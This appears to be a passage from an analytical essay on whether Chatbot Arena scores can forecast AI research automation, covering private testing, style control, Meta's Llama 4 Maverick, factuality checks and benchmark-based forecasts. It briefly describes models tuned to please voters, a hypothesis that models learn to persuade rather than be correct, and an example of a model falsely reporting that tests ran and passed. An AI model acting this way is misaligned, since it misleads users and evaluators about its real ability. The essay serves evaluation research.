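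The study's best-known finding concerns private testing. Arena let developers enter unreleased models under false names without having to publish the results. The study found 27 private variants from Meta in one month before the release of Llama 4. The practice was common by then. LMArena (2025) counted more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models in its first two years.

Publishing only the best of many scores exaggerates a model's strength, even if every variant is equally good, because each score contains some chance error and the highest is likely to have a lucky one. The main dispute was over the size of this effect. In the study's simulation, the gain passed 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and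 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. On the December 2025 board, models with about 3,000 votes have a margin of ±11 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5.6. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants will on average score 2.25 standard errors, or about 13 points, above its true strength. The excess shrinks as votes arrive after the release. With 3,000 votes from the test and 27,000 later ones, only about a tenth of it remains.

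The researchers also entered the same model twice under different names and got different scores. Arena replied that the two results, 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 with a margin of about 20, overlap and so differ only by chance. That is correct, but a developer who chooses the best of several scores exploits chance differences.

The calculation also assumes that the variants are equally good. If some please Arena's voters more than others, the best one has a real advantage in battles that new votes will not remove. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. This is less reassuring for a forecast of research ability, because a variant can win more votes without being better at research.

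The study also found unequal access to data. It estimated that models from Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, respectively. On some days, one large developer's models appeared in up to 34% of battles, ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI. LMArena answered that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said that open models had 40.9% of the battles, whereas it understood the study to claim only 8.8%. The study's total for open models is actually 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, with 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those with only their weights published.

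More Arena data could help a developer train a model for the kinds of prompts Arena receives. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't measure how much a model would gain in human votes. But such an advantage would persist through any number of new votes and could grow as developers collect more data, so it is a more serious worry for a long trend than lucky test scores are.

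Retirement affects the older models in the trend. Arena officially listed 47 of the 243 models as retired, but the study found that 205 had in practice disappeared from battles without notice. The two groups probably overlap. Of the silently retired models, 64% were open. According to the study, retirement can break the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and make rankings unreliable. This risk applies to every gap between old and new models that is estimated through a chain of past battles.

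LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and to label scores from heavy private testing as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. A "preliminary" label appeared on the leaderboard on 18 September 2025. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, it applies to scores based on votes cast before a model's release.

### Why first place is fragile

The order of the models near the top of the board can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast way to search for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking. On Chatbot Arena data, dropping 0.003% of the votes was enough to put a different model first.

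This is a worst case, because the method picks out the most influential votes. Removing the same number at random would almost never have that effect. The rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written prompts, were more robust. Replacing human voters with language models made no consistent difference to robustness.

The result matters less for extrapolating the scores than it may seem. Suppose A has beaten B in 501 of 1,000 battles, which puts it 0.7 points ahead. Without three of A's wins, B leads by 0.3 points. The leader changes, but the gap moves by only one point, and a chart of the top score would look the same.

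Ranks in the middle of the board are even less certain. The model in 18th place in December 2025 had 1,428 points with a margin of 6, and its rank spread ran from 14th to 39th. Under the method Arena adopted in November 2025, a model's best possible rank counts only the competitors whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank counts every competitor whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. When two dozen models lie within 15 points of each other, a margin of a few points produces a wide rank spread.

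An 11-point gain from private testing is enough to take first place, since the leader in November 2026 was only 7 points ahead, but it is small compared with a rise of several hundred points over three years. Private testing also affects the slope only if it becomes more or less common. If every leading model had an 11-point advantage on release, the whole line would be 11 points higher and just as steep.

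### Drift against a year's gains

From 5 December 2025 to 22 November 2026, the top score rose by 36 points, from 1,491 to 1,527. The four older models' scores moved by at most 2 points over most of that time. Relative to any one of them, the top score gained between 34 and 37 points over the year, so the drift visible in these scores is about a twentieth of that gain.

The months from March to December 2025 give a very different result. The printed top score rose by 87 points, but the size of the improvement depends on which unchanged model serves as the reference:

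| Reference | Top score's lead in March 2025 | Top score's lead in December 2025 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6 | 48 | +42 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 119 | 146 | +27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 169 | +12 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 218 | 205 | −13 |

Measured against GPT-4-0314, December's best model looks slightly weaker than March's, which is hard to believe. GPT-4.5 is probably the fairest reference because it was close to the top on both dates, so comparisons with it depend least on long chains of old battles. With GPT-4.5 as the reference, about half of the published rise was drift.

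A forecaster can avoid most of this damage by using one formula throughout. Arena's historical dataset makes this easier by listing text scores with and without style control separately. Where the method changes, the forecaster can also join the two parts of the series through models that appear in both, though the table shows that the result then depends heavily on which model is used.

Without correction, extending a line through the two printed top scores of 2025 gives a rise of 123 points a year and a forecast of 1,609 for 22 November 2026. The corrected forecast, which measures progress against GPT-4.5, gives 59 points a year and a score of 1,548. The actual score was 1,527, so the uncorrected forecast was 82 points too high and the corrected one was 21 points too high.

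## What voters reward: style, accuracy and the limits of judgement

The scale barely drifted in 2026, so the year's rise in the top score means that voters preferred the newer models' answers. The votes don't show whether voters chose an answer because it was correct or because it was long and neatly laid out, and only correctness has much to do with research.

### How style control works

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of the leaderboard, above models that many users thought more capable. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, attributed this to the model's distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing slightly too many requests. The article drew partly on a reading of battles between the two models.

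In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to correct for the first of these. It uses four features of each answer: its length in tokens, and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the program calculates the relative difference between the two answers:

(value for A − value for B) / (value for A + value for B)

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes a given difference count for more when the answers are short. A 20-token gap gives a relative difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20.

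The program rescales these differences so that their effects can be compared, then adds them to the Bradley–Terry fit as covariates:

log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold

The fit estimates the four γ coefficients together with the models' scores. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the same model writes long answers in some battles and short ones in others. If models tend to win more often when they write more than their opponents, the fit attributes those extra wins to length.

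The table gives the coefficients that LMSYS found. The last column converts them to Arena points, assuming that each feature was rescaled so that one unit equals one standard deviation, which is the usual choice.

| Feature | Coefficient | Equivalent in points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 3 |

Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, a gap of 70 points, and A's answers are typically one such unit longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length and leaves A 27 points ahead.

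Formatting looks almost irrelevant in this table, but long answers also tend to contain more lists, so the features compete for the same credit. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The two kinds of correction also affected models differently, as the overall rankings show (models can share a rank):

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
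|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After correcting for style, the two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped in the ranking, and the two Claude models rose. The same happened on hard prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. The corrected order was closer to what users had expected, which is some evidence that the correction works. ChatGPT-4o-latest kept first place throughout, so style alone didn't explain its lead.

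Style control relies on past votes, not on an experiment that changes an answer's length but keeps its content the same. LMSYS acknowledged that length and quality may rise together for reasons that the statistical fit doesn't include. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the working makes a model's answer both longer and more likely to be correct. The fit may attribute the resulting wins to length. Style control could therefore penalise a model for writing out a proof in full, which is a flaw in a measure of research ability.

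Style control began as an option and was still optional on 7 April 2025, when a news report described how switching it on changed the ranking. It was evidently the default for text by 26 August 2025, when Arena exempted the search leaderboard. Arena did so because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it wanted to study the difference first.

If the effect of style depends on the task, it may also change over time, since voters can get used to long lists or tire of them. A single set of style coefficients fitted to several years of votes would then correct too much in some years and too little in others.

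The four features also leave out most of what people mean by style. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena extended the method after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. The new version adds the number of emoji and a five-step rating of the answer's sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena gives a similar warning about this version, since positive answers may also tend to be better. Neither version accounts for flattery or for answers that sound more certain than the evidence justifies.

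### Llama 4 Maverick

The most widely discussed case of a model tuned for Arena's voters came in April 2025, when Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That score put it in second place, but the version people could download was a different model.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In these, the model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies.

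LMArena also added the downloadable version of Meta's Maverick to its leaderboard. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*. But it scored 50, level with GPT-4o, on an index of seven standard tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models.

The case also gives a rough test of style control. With the correction for length and formatting switched on, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, with 1,307 points. The 110-point difference between its two scores doesn't measure the effect of style, because the scores come from separate fits and many other models' scores changed as well. The drop of three places is small compared with the thirty places between the two versions of Maverick, so most of the experimental version's appeal to voters remained after the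 correction. That remaining advantage may not all be style, because Meta may also have improved this version in other ways.

A few weeks later, in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena argued that any sizeable gain in score "has to come from substantial model improvements". If anything that makes users prefer a model's answers counts as an improvement, the experimental Maverick was better by about thirty places, but nobody has argued that it was better at research by a similar amount.

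Like private testing, such tuning distorts a trend's slope only if its effect changes over time. If developers get better at it each year, part of the slope comes from tuning. LMArena's policy change addressed only the mismatch between the model tested and the model released, so a developer can still release a model tuned this way and keep its score.

### Checking claims that voters don't check

Style control adjusts for features that might distract voters from errors. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with an automated check of the models' claims. It explained that voters may miss false claims because checking facts by hand is slow.

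The check starts with a random sample of real battles. Software splits each answer into claims and keeps those that can be verified on the web. It would keep a claim about the default setting of a function in PyTorch, a programming library, but not the opinion that the current president is doing a good job. AI agents with search tools then estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and Arena adjusts their estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.

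Each battle then gets a factuality result, which depends on the average probability of truth, p, across each answer's claims:

- If both answers make checkable claims, the one with the higher average wins, and a larger difference makes a stronger win.
- If only one answer makes such claims and they are true overall, the result is a tie.
- If only one answer makes such claims and they are false overall, that answer loses.
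- If neither answer makes any, the battle has no factuality result.

A strong win counts almost as a full vote and a narrow one as little more than a tie. For two answers that both make claims, A's share of the win has the form

1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/T))

where T is a constant that sets how quickly a difference in accuracy becomes a clear win. Arena chooses T so that factuality results vary about as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, for illustration, an answer with an average of 95% would take 73% of the win against an answer with 85%.

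Arena's combined ranking fits one set of scores to votes and factuality results, with a default weight of 25% on factuality and 75% on votes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that 25% is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still reflecting voters' preferences. The combined ranking is optional, so the default text scores still depend on votes alone.

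Arena checked more than 2 million claims, 1.3 million of them from about 130,000 text battles and the rest from about 40,000 search battles. In text battles, the average answer made five checkable claims, and 87% of claims were true. If every claim were equally likely to be false, independently of the others, an answer with five claims would have a 50% chance of containing at least one false one. Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the real share of answers with a false claim is likely lower, but voters must still see false claims often.

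Comparing models' preference scores with their factuality scores, Arena found only a weak positive correlation and called the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that one provides little information about the other. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. The pattern differed by developer:

| Developer | Effect of giving factuality more weight |
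|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | Scores rose or stayed level |
| SpaceXAI, also known as xAI (Grok) | Scores rose or stayed level |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Scores fell or stayed level |
| Google (Gemini) | Scores fell or stayed level |
| Meta (Muse Spark 1.1) | Score fell heavily |
| Baidu (Ernie 5.1) | Score fell heavily |

Most open models fell too. Arena's text leaderboard of 18 November 2026 has three Gemini models in the top three places and Meta's Muse Wonder in fourth. All four are newer than the July study, so its results can't establish how accurate they are, but their developers' earlier models did better on votes than on facts.

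The most important result for forecasting is that preference scores rose for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's flagship models became steadily more factual, with SpaceXAI's improving in recent releases. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about the same over the preceding year. The Gemini 2.5 models, from 2025, were still the most factual Gemini models, and Opus 4.8 was the first later version of Claude Opus to match Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A forecaster who took rising preference scores as a sign of growing accuracy would have been wrong about several leading developers.

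Factuality is also a flawed measure of quality, since a model that refuses every question makes no false claims. Arena describes the factuality check as "very pedantic" and gives the example of a long, helpful answer that is 90% true losing to a nearly empty one that is entirely true. Most people would prefer the long answer unless the stakes were very high. Some of the gap between preference and factuality therefore comes from voters reasonably valuing more information, so the weak correlation doesn't show that they ignore errors.

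Arena also argues that rewarding style isn't a mistake, because communicating well with people is essential in chat. The same is partly true of research, where someone has to understand a result before they can use it. So a vote for a clear answer is not always an error. But this doesn't establish how much clarity should count, and a weight that suits everyday chat may be far too high for work whose main product is a correct finding.

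The factuality check also omits the claims that matter most in research. A new result isn't on the web yet, so a search agent can't verify it. The check also doesn't cover claims about the model's own work, such as Arena's example of a model that reports running all the tests and passing them when it ran nothing. An AI system that did research without supervision would make such claims constantly, and the combined ranking does not penalise false ones.

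### How much expert prompts can move the score

Even if voters always recognised the better answer, a gain in research ability could affect the overall score only through prompts that require it. Arena Expert, a category launched in November 2025, contains prompts chosen for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. Arena reported that these made up 5.5% of all prompts, compared with about a third for the older Hard category.

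Suppose that a new model wins every battle on an expert prompt and splits all the others evenly. Its overall win rate is

0.055 × 100% + 0.945 × 50% = 52.75%

which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(52.75/47.25), or about 19 points. Smaller advantages on expert prompts have smaller effects:

| Expert battles won | Lead on expert prompts alone | Overall win rate | Overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|
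| 65% | 108 | 50.8% | 6 |
| 75% | 191 | 51.4% | 10 |
| 90% | 382 | 52.2% | 15 |
| 100% | No finite value | 52.75% | 19 |

A gain of 19 points would have been enough to take first place in November 2026 and equals about half of the top score's rise over the previous year. But a model could gain the same 19 points by winning 52.75% of battles on every kind of prompt, for instance because its tone is slightly more pleasant. Readers could not tell from the overall score how the model had gained them.

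The calculation assumes that expert prompts receive 5.5% of the weight in the fit, that there are no ties, and that voters always pick the better answer. The expert share may have grown since May 2026, when Arena began counting converted chats, which contain more hard prompts. If it doubled to 11%, winning every expert battle would give a lead of about 38 points.

The assumption of an even split elsewhere is harsher, because a model that became much better at expert questions would probably also write better code and solve more ordinary hard problems. If it won every battle in the Hard category, which makes up a third of the total, and split the rest evenly, it would lead by about 120 points. The 19-point upper limit therefore applies only to an ability that shows in expert prompts alone.

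Real scores show that a large expert advantage can indeed disappear in the overall ranking. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared general and expert scores for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control applied:

| Model | General score | Expert score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (non-thinking) | 1,460 | 1,545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 | −25 |

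In general battles, Grok 4.1 was 5 points ahead, almost a tie. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 led by 105 points, so it should win about 65% of those battles. Under the assumptions above, an expert lead of that size adds only about 6 points to the overall score, so a slight disadvantage on other prompts was enough to cancel it. The +85 and −25 each depend on how LMArena aligned the two scales, but the 110-point difference between them does not. In Arena's factuality study, Grok 4.1 was also one of the models that became less accurate than their predecessors.

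Most models' expert and general scores were closer. The median difference was +15 for "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and −9 for the others. But a few dozen points is still large compared with the gaps near the top of the leaderboard. More reasoning also doesn't always bring a larger gain in the expert scores. Opus 4.5's thinking version gained 52 points, while the version without it gained 85.

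These results support a common reply to Arena's critics, that people should use the category boards instead of the overall score. Frick's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* takes the idea further with a program that produces a separate leaderboard for each prompt. On Arena data, these leaderboards captured differences between models better than the averaged one. A system that used them to send each prompt to a suitable model reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, so the method can predict votes very well.

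A forecaster interested in research should prefer the Expert series to the overall one because it removes the dilution, although it has fewer votes and therefore wider margins. Its prompts are still far from research projects. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by a member of Arena's staff, gives three examples of expert software prompts: requests for a detailed game-design document, for help configuring a hobbyist's autonomous system, and for refinements to an AI agent so that it can run daily without supervision. AI research surely makes up only a small part of the category. If it made up, say, 0.5% of all Arena prompts, winning every one of those battles would raise the overall score by less than 2 points.

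### Whether voters can judge research-level answers

The 19-point calculation assumed perfect voters. That assumption is hard to defend for research questions, because the people who ask them often don't know the answers, and checking two candidate answers can take far longer than reading them.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had a language model write answers with deliberate faults, then asked crowd workers, experts and other language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The questions were ordinary ones, so the errors should have been easier to find than errors in a research argument.

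A simple example shows how such judgements can affect a rating. Suppose model A is always right about a set of research questions, while model B is always wrong but writes more attractively. Voters who can spot B's errors choose A, and the others choose B 60% of the time.

| Voters who can spot the error | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 20% | 52% | 14 |
| 10% | 46% | −28 |

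When only a tenth of voters can spot the error, model B, which is always wrong, is rated higher than model A, which is always right. If style control completely removed B's style advantage, the other voters would split evenly, and A would win 55% of battles and lead by 35 points. That lead puts the models in the right order but understates the difference in their accuracy, because style control can't supply the judgements that most voters were unable to make.

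Such voters could make a forecast wrong in either direction. Once two models' answers are too advanced for most voters to check, further progress in research ability produces few extra votes, so the score can level off while the ability keeps growing. A forecast based on the score would then predict automation too late. If developers keep making answers more pleasant, the score can rise without any progress in research ability, and the forecast would predict automation too early.

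Arena's votes contain some evidence that people notice progress on difficult work. Gostev counted how often voters chose "both are bad" in battles between the top 25 models. The share was 17% to 20% before the first reasoning models, fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, and then fell to about 9%. On expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It also fell a great deal in mathematics, where it started at 25% to 27%, but less in medicine, finance and law.

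Unlike a rating, this share of "both are bad" votes has a natural zero, and it fell even though users may have started to ask for harder things. It is the best sign in Arena's data that models became more useful to experts in absolute terms and didn't merely overtake one another. But it measures satisfaction at the time of the vote. A voter who misses an error will not press "both are bad", so a falling share could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to find.

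Gostev's own test, BullshitBench, checks for this kind of failure with about 155 nonsensical questions. A language model grades whether each answer objects to the premise. One question is how much of the variation in a team's software deployment frequency is due to its indentation style versus the average length of its variable names. A Claude Sonnet model replied that no one could meaningfully measure this. A Gemini model first objected, then argued that both were strong indicators of a team's engineering culture.

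In Gostev's results from early 2026, the latest Claude models objected to the nonsense most reliably, while the GPT and Gemini models went along with it about half the time. Researchers have to recognise badly posed questions, but newer releases from OpenAI and Google did not do this consistently better than older ones, even though their Arena scores had been rising. Extra reasoning sometimes made the results worse. GPT-5.4 would question the premise in one line and then spend many paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway.

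## Forecasts that used Arena scores to reach a date

Arena scores could help a forecaster even if the voters aren't good judges of research, as long as models that win more votes also tend to do better at research tasks. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well among schoolchildren without measuring it, because older children have bigger feet and read better.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) is the closest attempt so far to use Arena ratings to predict when AI will be able to do research. The team came from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They forecast when AI would reach an expert-level score on a test of machine-learning engineering, which is well short of research automation.

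### Six routes from a date to a test result

The team compared six ways to predict how the best model of a given time will score on a benchmark, meaning a fixed test. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training it. The one-step methods go straight from there to the benchmark result:

result = σ(a·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

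Here x is the date or the logarithm of the compute. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, rises fastest in the middle and levels off near 1. It suits a test with a minimum and a maximum score.

The other four methods are two-step forecasts. They first predict a general capability score with a straight line, then turn the score into a benchmark result with a sigmoid. With the date t as the starting point, the two steps are

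score = c·t + d

result = σ(e·score + f)

The team tried the Arena score and a quantity called PC-1 as the general score. PC-1 is a weighted sum of a model's results on many benchmarks, with the weights chosen to account for as much of the variation between models as possible. In earlier work by other researchers, PC-1 accounted for about 80% of that variation, so a model that is good at one test is usually good at the rest.

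The straight line uses only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. The sigmoid in the second step uses every model with both scores, on the assumption that general capability relates to test results in the same way for weak and strong models.

### How the routes did on past data

Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods by backtesting them, which means using only earlier data to predict results that were already known. They took 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tests open models on six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and expert knowledge. After sorting the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, they fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

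The table gives each method's typical error on frontier models (the root mean square error). An error of 0.095 is about 9.5 percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark result | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Arena score | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Using the Arena score as an intermediate step reduced the error of a date-based forecast by about a quarter, and using PC-1 reduced it by about a third. When the forecast started from compute instead, the Arena score made it much worse. Few of the 38 models were on the frontier, so all six errors are noisy, and the gap between the date-based errors for the Arena score (0.095) and PC-1 (0.082) could easily be chance.

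A second test gives stronger support for using the ratings. It skips the first step and asks how well a benchmark result follows from a predictor whose value is already known. Because every model counts in this test, it has more data:

| Known quantity | Error in predicting benchmark results |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Arena score | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

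A model's Arena score therefore predicted its exam results better than its release date or the compute that went into it. This also answers an objection to the shoe-size argument, that Arena scores and test results might correlate only because both rise over time. If that were the only reason, the release date would have predicted the results just as well.

PC-1 did better in both comparisons, but the team used Arena scores for its real forecasts because nearly all of the leading companies' models had one. Many of those models lacked the full set of benchmark results needed to compute PC-1. PC-1 also stops rising once models reach full marks on its benchmarks, whereas Arena scores have no maximum.

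The backtest covered open models answering exam-style questions, while the forecasts are about the best models of all kinds working as agents with tools.

### The forecasts for agents

The team chose three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix real problems reported in open-source software. Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research engineering.

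For the first two, the team ran 17 models in a simple agent program with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and capped each run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified this way, while the best public program using the same model solved 62.2%. The difference comes from elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get the most out of a model. The team therefore made a low-elicitation forecast from its own runs and a high-elicitation forecast that also included the best public results.

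| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Milestone | Forecast date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90%, high elicitation | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90%, high elicitation | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, low elicitation | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

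RE-Bench comes closest to research automation. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, built it from seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making code run faster without changing its output. Each problem starts from a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0. A strong expert solution scores 1, and a better one can score more. METR gave human experts eight hours per attempt, and about a quarter of their attempts reached 1. The milestone therefore represents good expert work on a well-defined problem that takes about a day. It leaves out choosing the problem, which is a large part of research.

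The interval for RE-Bench is almost eight years wide. The team computed it by bootstrapping, refitting the forecast to 10,000 random samples drawn from the data with repeats allowed. METR had supplied scores for only eight models, so leaving out one or two could move the date by years.

### Where the date comes from

Putting the first step of the two-step forecast into the second gives

result = σ(e(c·t + d) + f) = σ(ec·t + (ed + f))

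This is again a sigmoid in time, exactly like the one-step method, with a = ec and b = ed + f. The Arena score has disappeared from the formula. Solving for the date t* when the result reaches a threshold y* gives

t* = (ln(y*/(1 − y*)) − f − ed) / (ec)

Suppose Arena added a constant k to every score. The line's starting level would change from d to d + k, and the refitted sigmoid would have f − ek in place of f. The sum that matters is

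e(d + k) + (f − ek) = ed + f

so the date stays the same. If Arena instead stretched the scale by a factor m, c and d would become m times as large and e would shrink to e/m, which leaves the date unchanged too.

In an invented example, the top Arena score is 1,300 at the start of 2025 and rises by 80 points a year, and models solve half of a benchmark once they reach 1,380. The best model should then solve half of it at the start of 2026. If every score were 500 points higher, the top score would start at 1,800 and models would solve half of the benchmark at 1,880, so the date would still be the start of 2026.

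The arbitrary origin of Arena's scale therefore does not matter in this kind of forecast. The benchmark supplies the threshold, and on RE-Bench the threshold refers to human work because an expert wrote the solution that scores 1. The votes only help to estimate how fast models approach that threshold. They help because the first step can use data from leading models that were never tested on the benchmark, and the second step can use data from models that were never on the frontier. A direct fit to eight RE-Bench results would include only a handful of frontier models.

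The cancellation works only if both steps use scores from the same rating pool. Pimpale and colleagues caution that a rating is "only meaningful in relationship to the exact rating pool" that produced it. They suggest reading any forecast score as how good a model would be if it scored that far above the models of early 2025.

Using the team's sigmoid with scores from a later leaderboard would soon produce errors. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o gained 60 points between March and December 2025, although the model itself did not change. In a rough fit, the Arena scores of the leading models in the team's agent data rise by about 77 points a year, so with the old sigmoid those 60 points would count as about nine months of progress.

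### The effect of RE-Bench's assumed maximum

An ordinary sigmoid levels off at 1, so it could never reach an expert score of 1. For RE-Bench, the team stretched the curve:

result = 1.67 × σ(ec·t + (ed + f))

RE-Bench's developers estimated the best achievable score on each problem, and 1.67 is the average of those estimates. It affects the date because the same early results imply different later scores if the curve's upper limit is higher or lower.

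The two published forecasts, 0.73 in January 2026 and 1.0 in December 2026, are enough to estimate the size of the effect. They imply a curve that passes through about 0.26 in January 2024 and 0.46 in January 2025. Keeping those two earlier values and changing only the maximum gives these dates:

| Assumed maximum | Curve reaches 1.0 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Never |
| 1.2 | August 2027 |
| 1.67 | December 2026 |
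| 2.0 | October 2026 |
| 2.5 | Late August 2026 |

(These dates are approximate, because the published December date comes from the resampled fits and the 0.73 from a single fit to all the data.)

Raising the assumed maximum from 1.67 to 2.5 moves the date by only about three months, but lowering it to 1.2 delays the date by eight. The assumed maximum matters most if the expert solutions are already close to the best possible, which can't be determined from the votes or the early test results.

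### How the forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, 6 points below the high-elicitation forecast of 87% for January 2026. That gap is within the method's typical backtest error.

The low-elicitation forecast of 54% did much worse. Anthropic had already reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, using an agent with only a command line and a file editor. Those tools resembled the ones in the team's simple program, though the model had far more room to reason. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), reports that some of the researchers had thought the estimates too conservative, because almost all the data came from models that didn't use extra computation to reason before answering.

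The benchmark itself has turned out to be faulty. OpenAI published an audit in February 2026, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass those tests, the maximum score would be about 84%, below both the 87% forecast and the 90% milestone. The team had assumed a maximum of 100% for its sigmoid. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

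The RE-Bench forecast is harder to judge. A fair check of the 0.73 would need METR's original tasks and similarly light elicitation, because a better agent program or a longer time limit can raise the same model's score. The interval for the expert-level milestone is hard to prove wrong at this stage. If a model reached 1.0 at any time after August 2025, the date falls inside the interval, and if no model has reached 1.0 yet, more than six years of the interval remain.

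### The GPT-5 check and the persuasion hypothesis

A later post on the forum LessWrong, *What is LMArena actually measuring*, tested the straight line in the first step against newer models. It gave the line as

score = 159.42 × year − 321,514.88

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the year is 2025.6 and the predicted score is 1,406. The actual scores were 1,430 for the chat version and 1,442 for the version with high reasoning effort. Two other models were further above the line. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,455 against a predicted 1,384, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 1,418 against 1,375.

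The post's preferred explanation, which it offers tentatively, is persuasion. Many questions have no clear right answer, so training on human feedback could teach models to convince voters when they can't be more correct. The post notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 also did badly on Spiral-Bench, which tests whether a model encourages a user's delusions. It lists several rival explanations:

- The relation between time and score was never a straight line, and there were too few frontier models to show this.
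- Models that reason step by step before answering started a new and faster trend.
- LMArena changed its methods, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

Old leaderboard scores can help test these explanations. If newly persuasive models had pushed scores above the trend in 2025, earlier leading models would lie close to the trend line. The table applies the post's formula to four of these earlier models, using their scores from the 21 March 2025 leaderboard.

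| Model | Version date | Score predicted by the line | Score in March 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | March 2023 | 1,023 | 1,186 | +163 |
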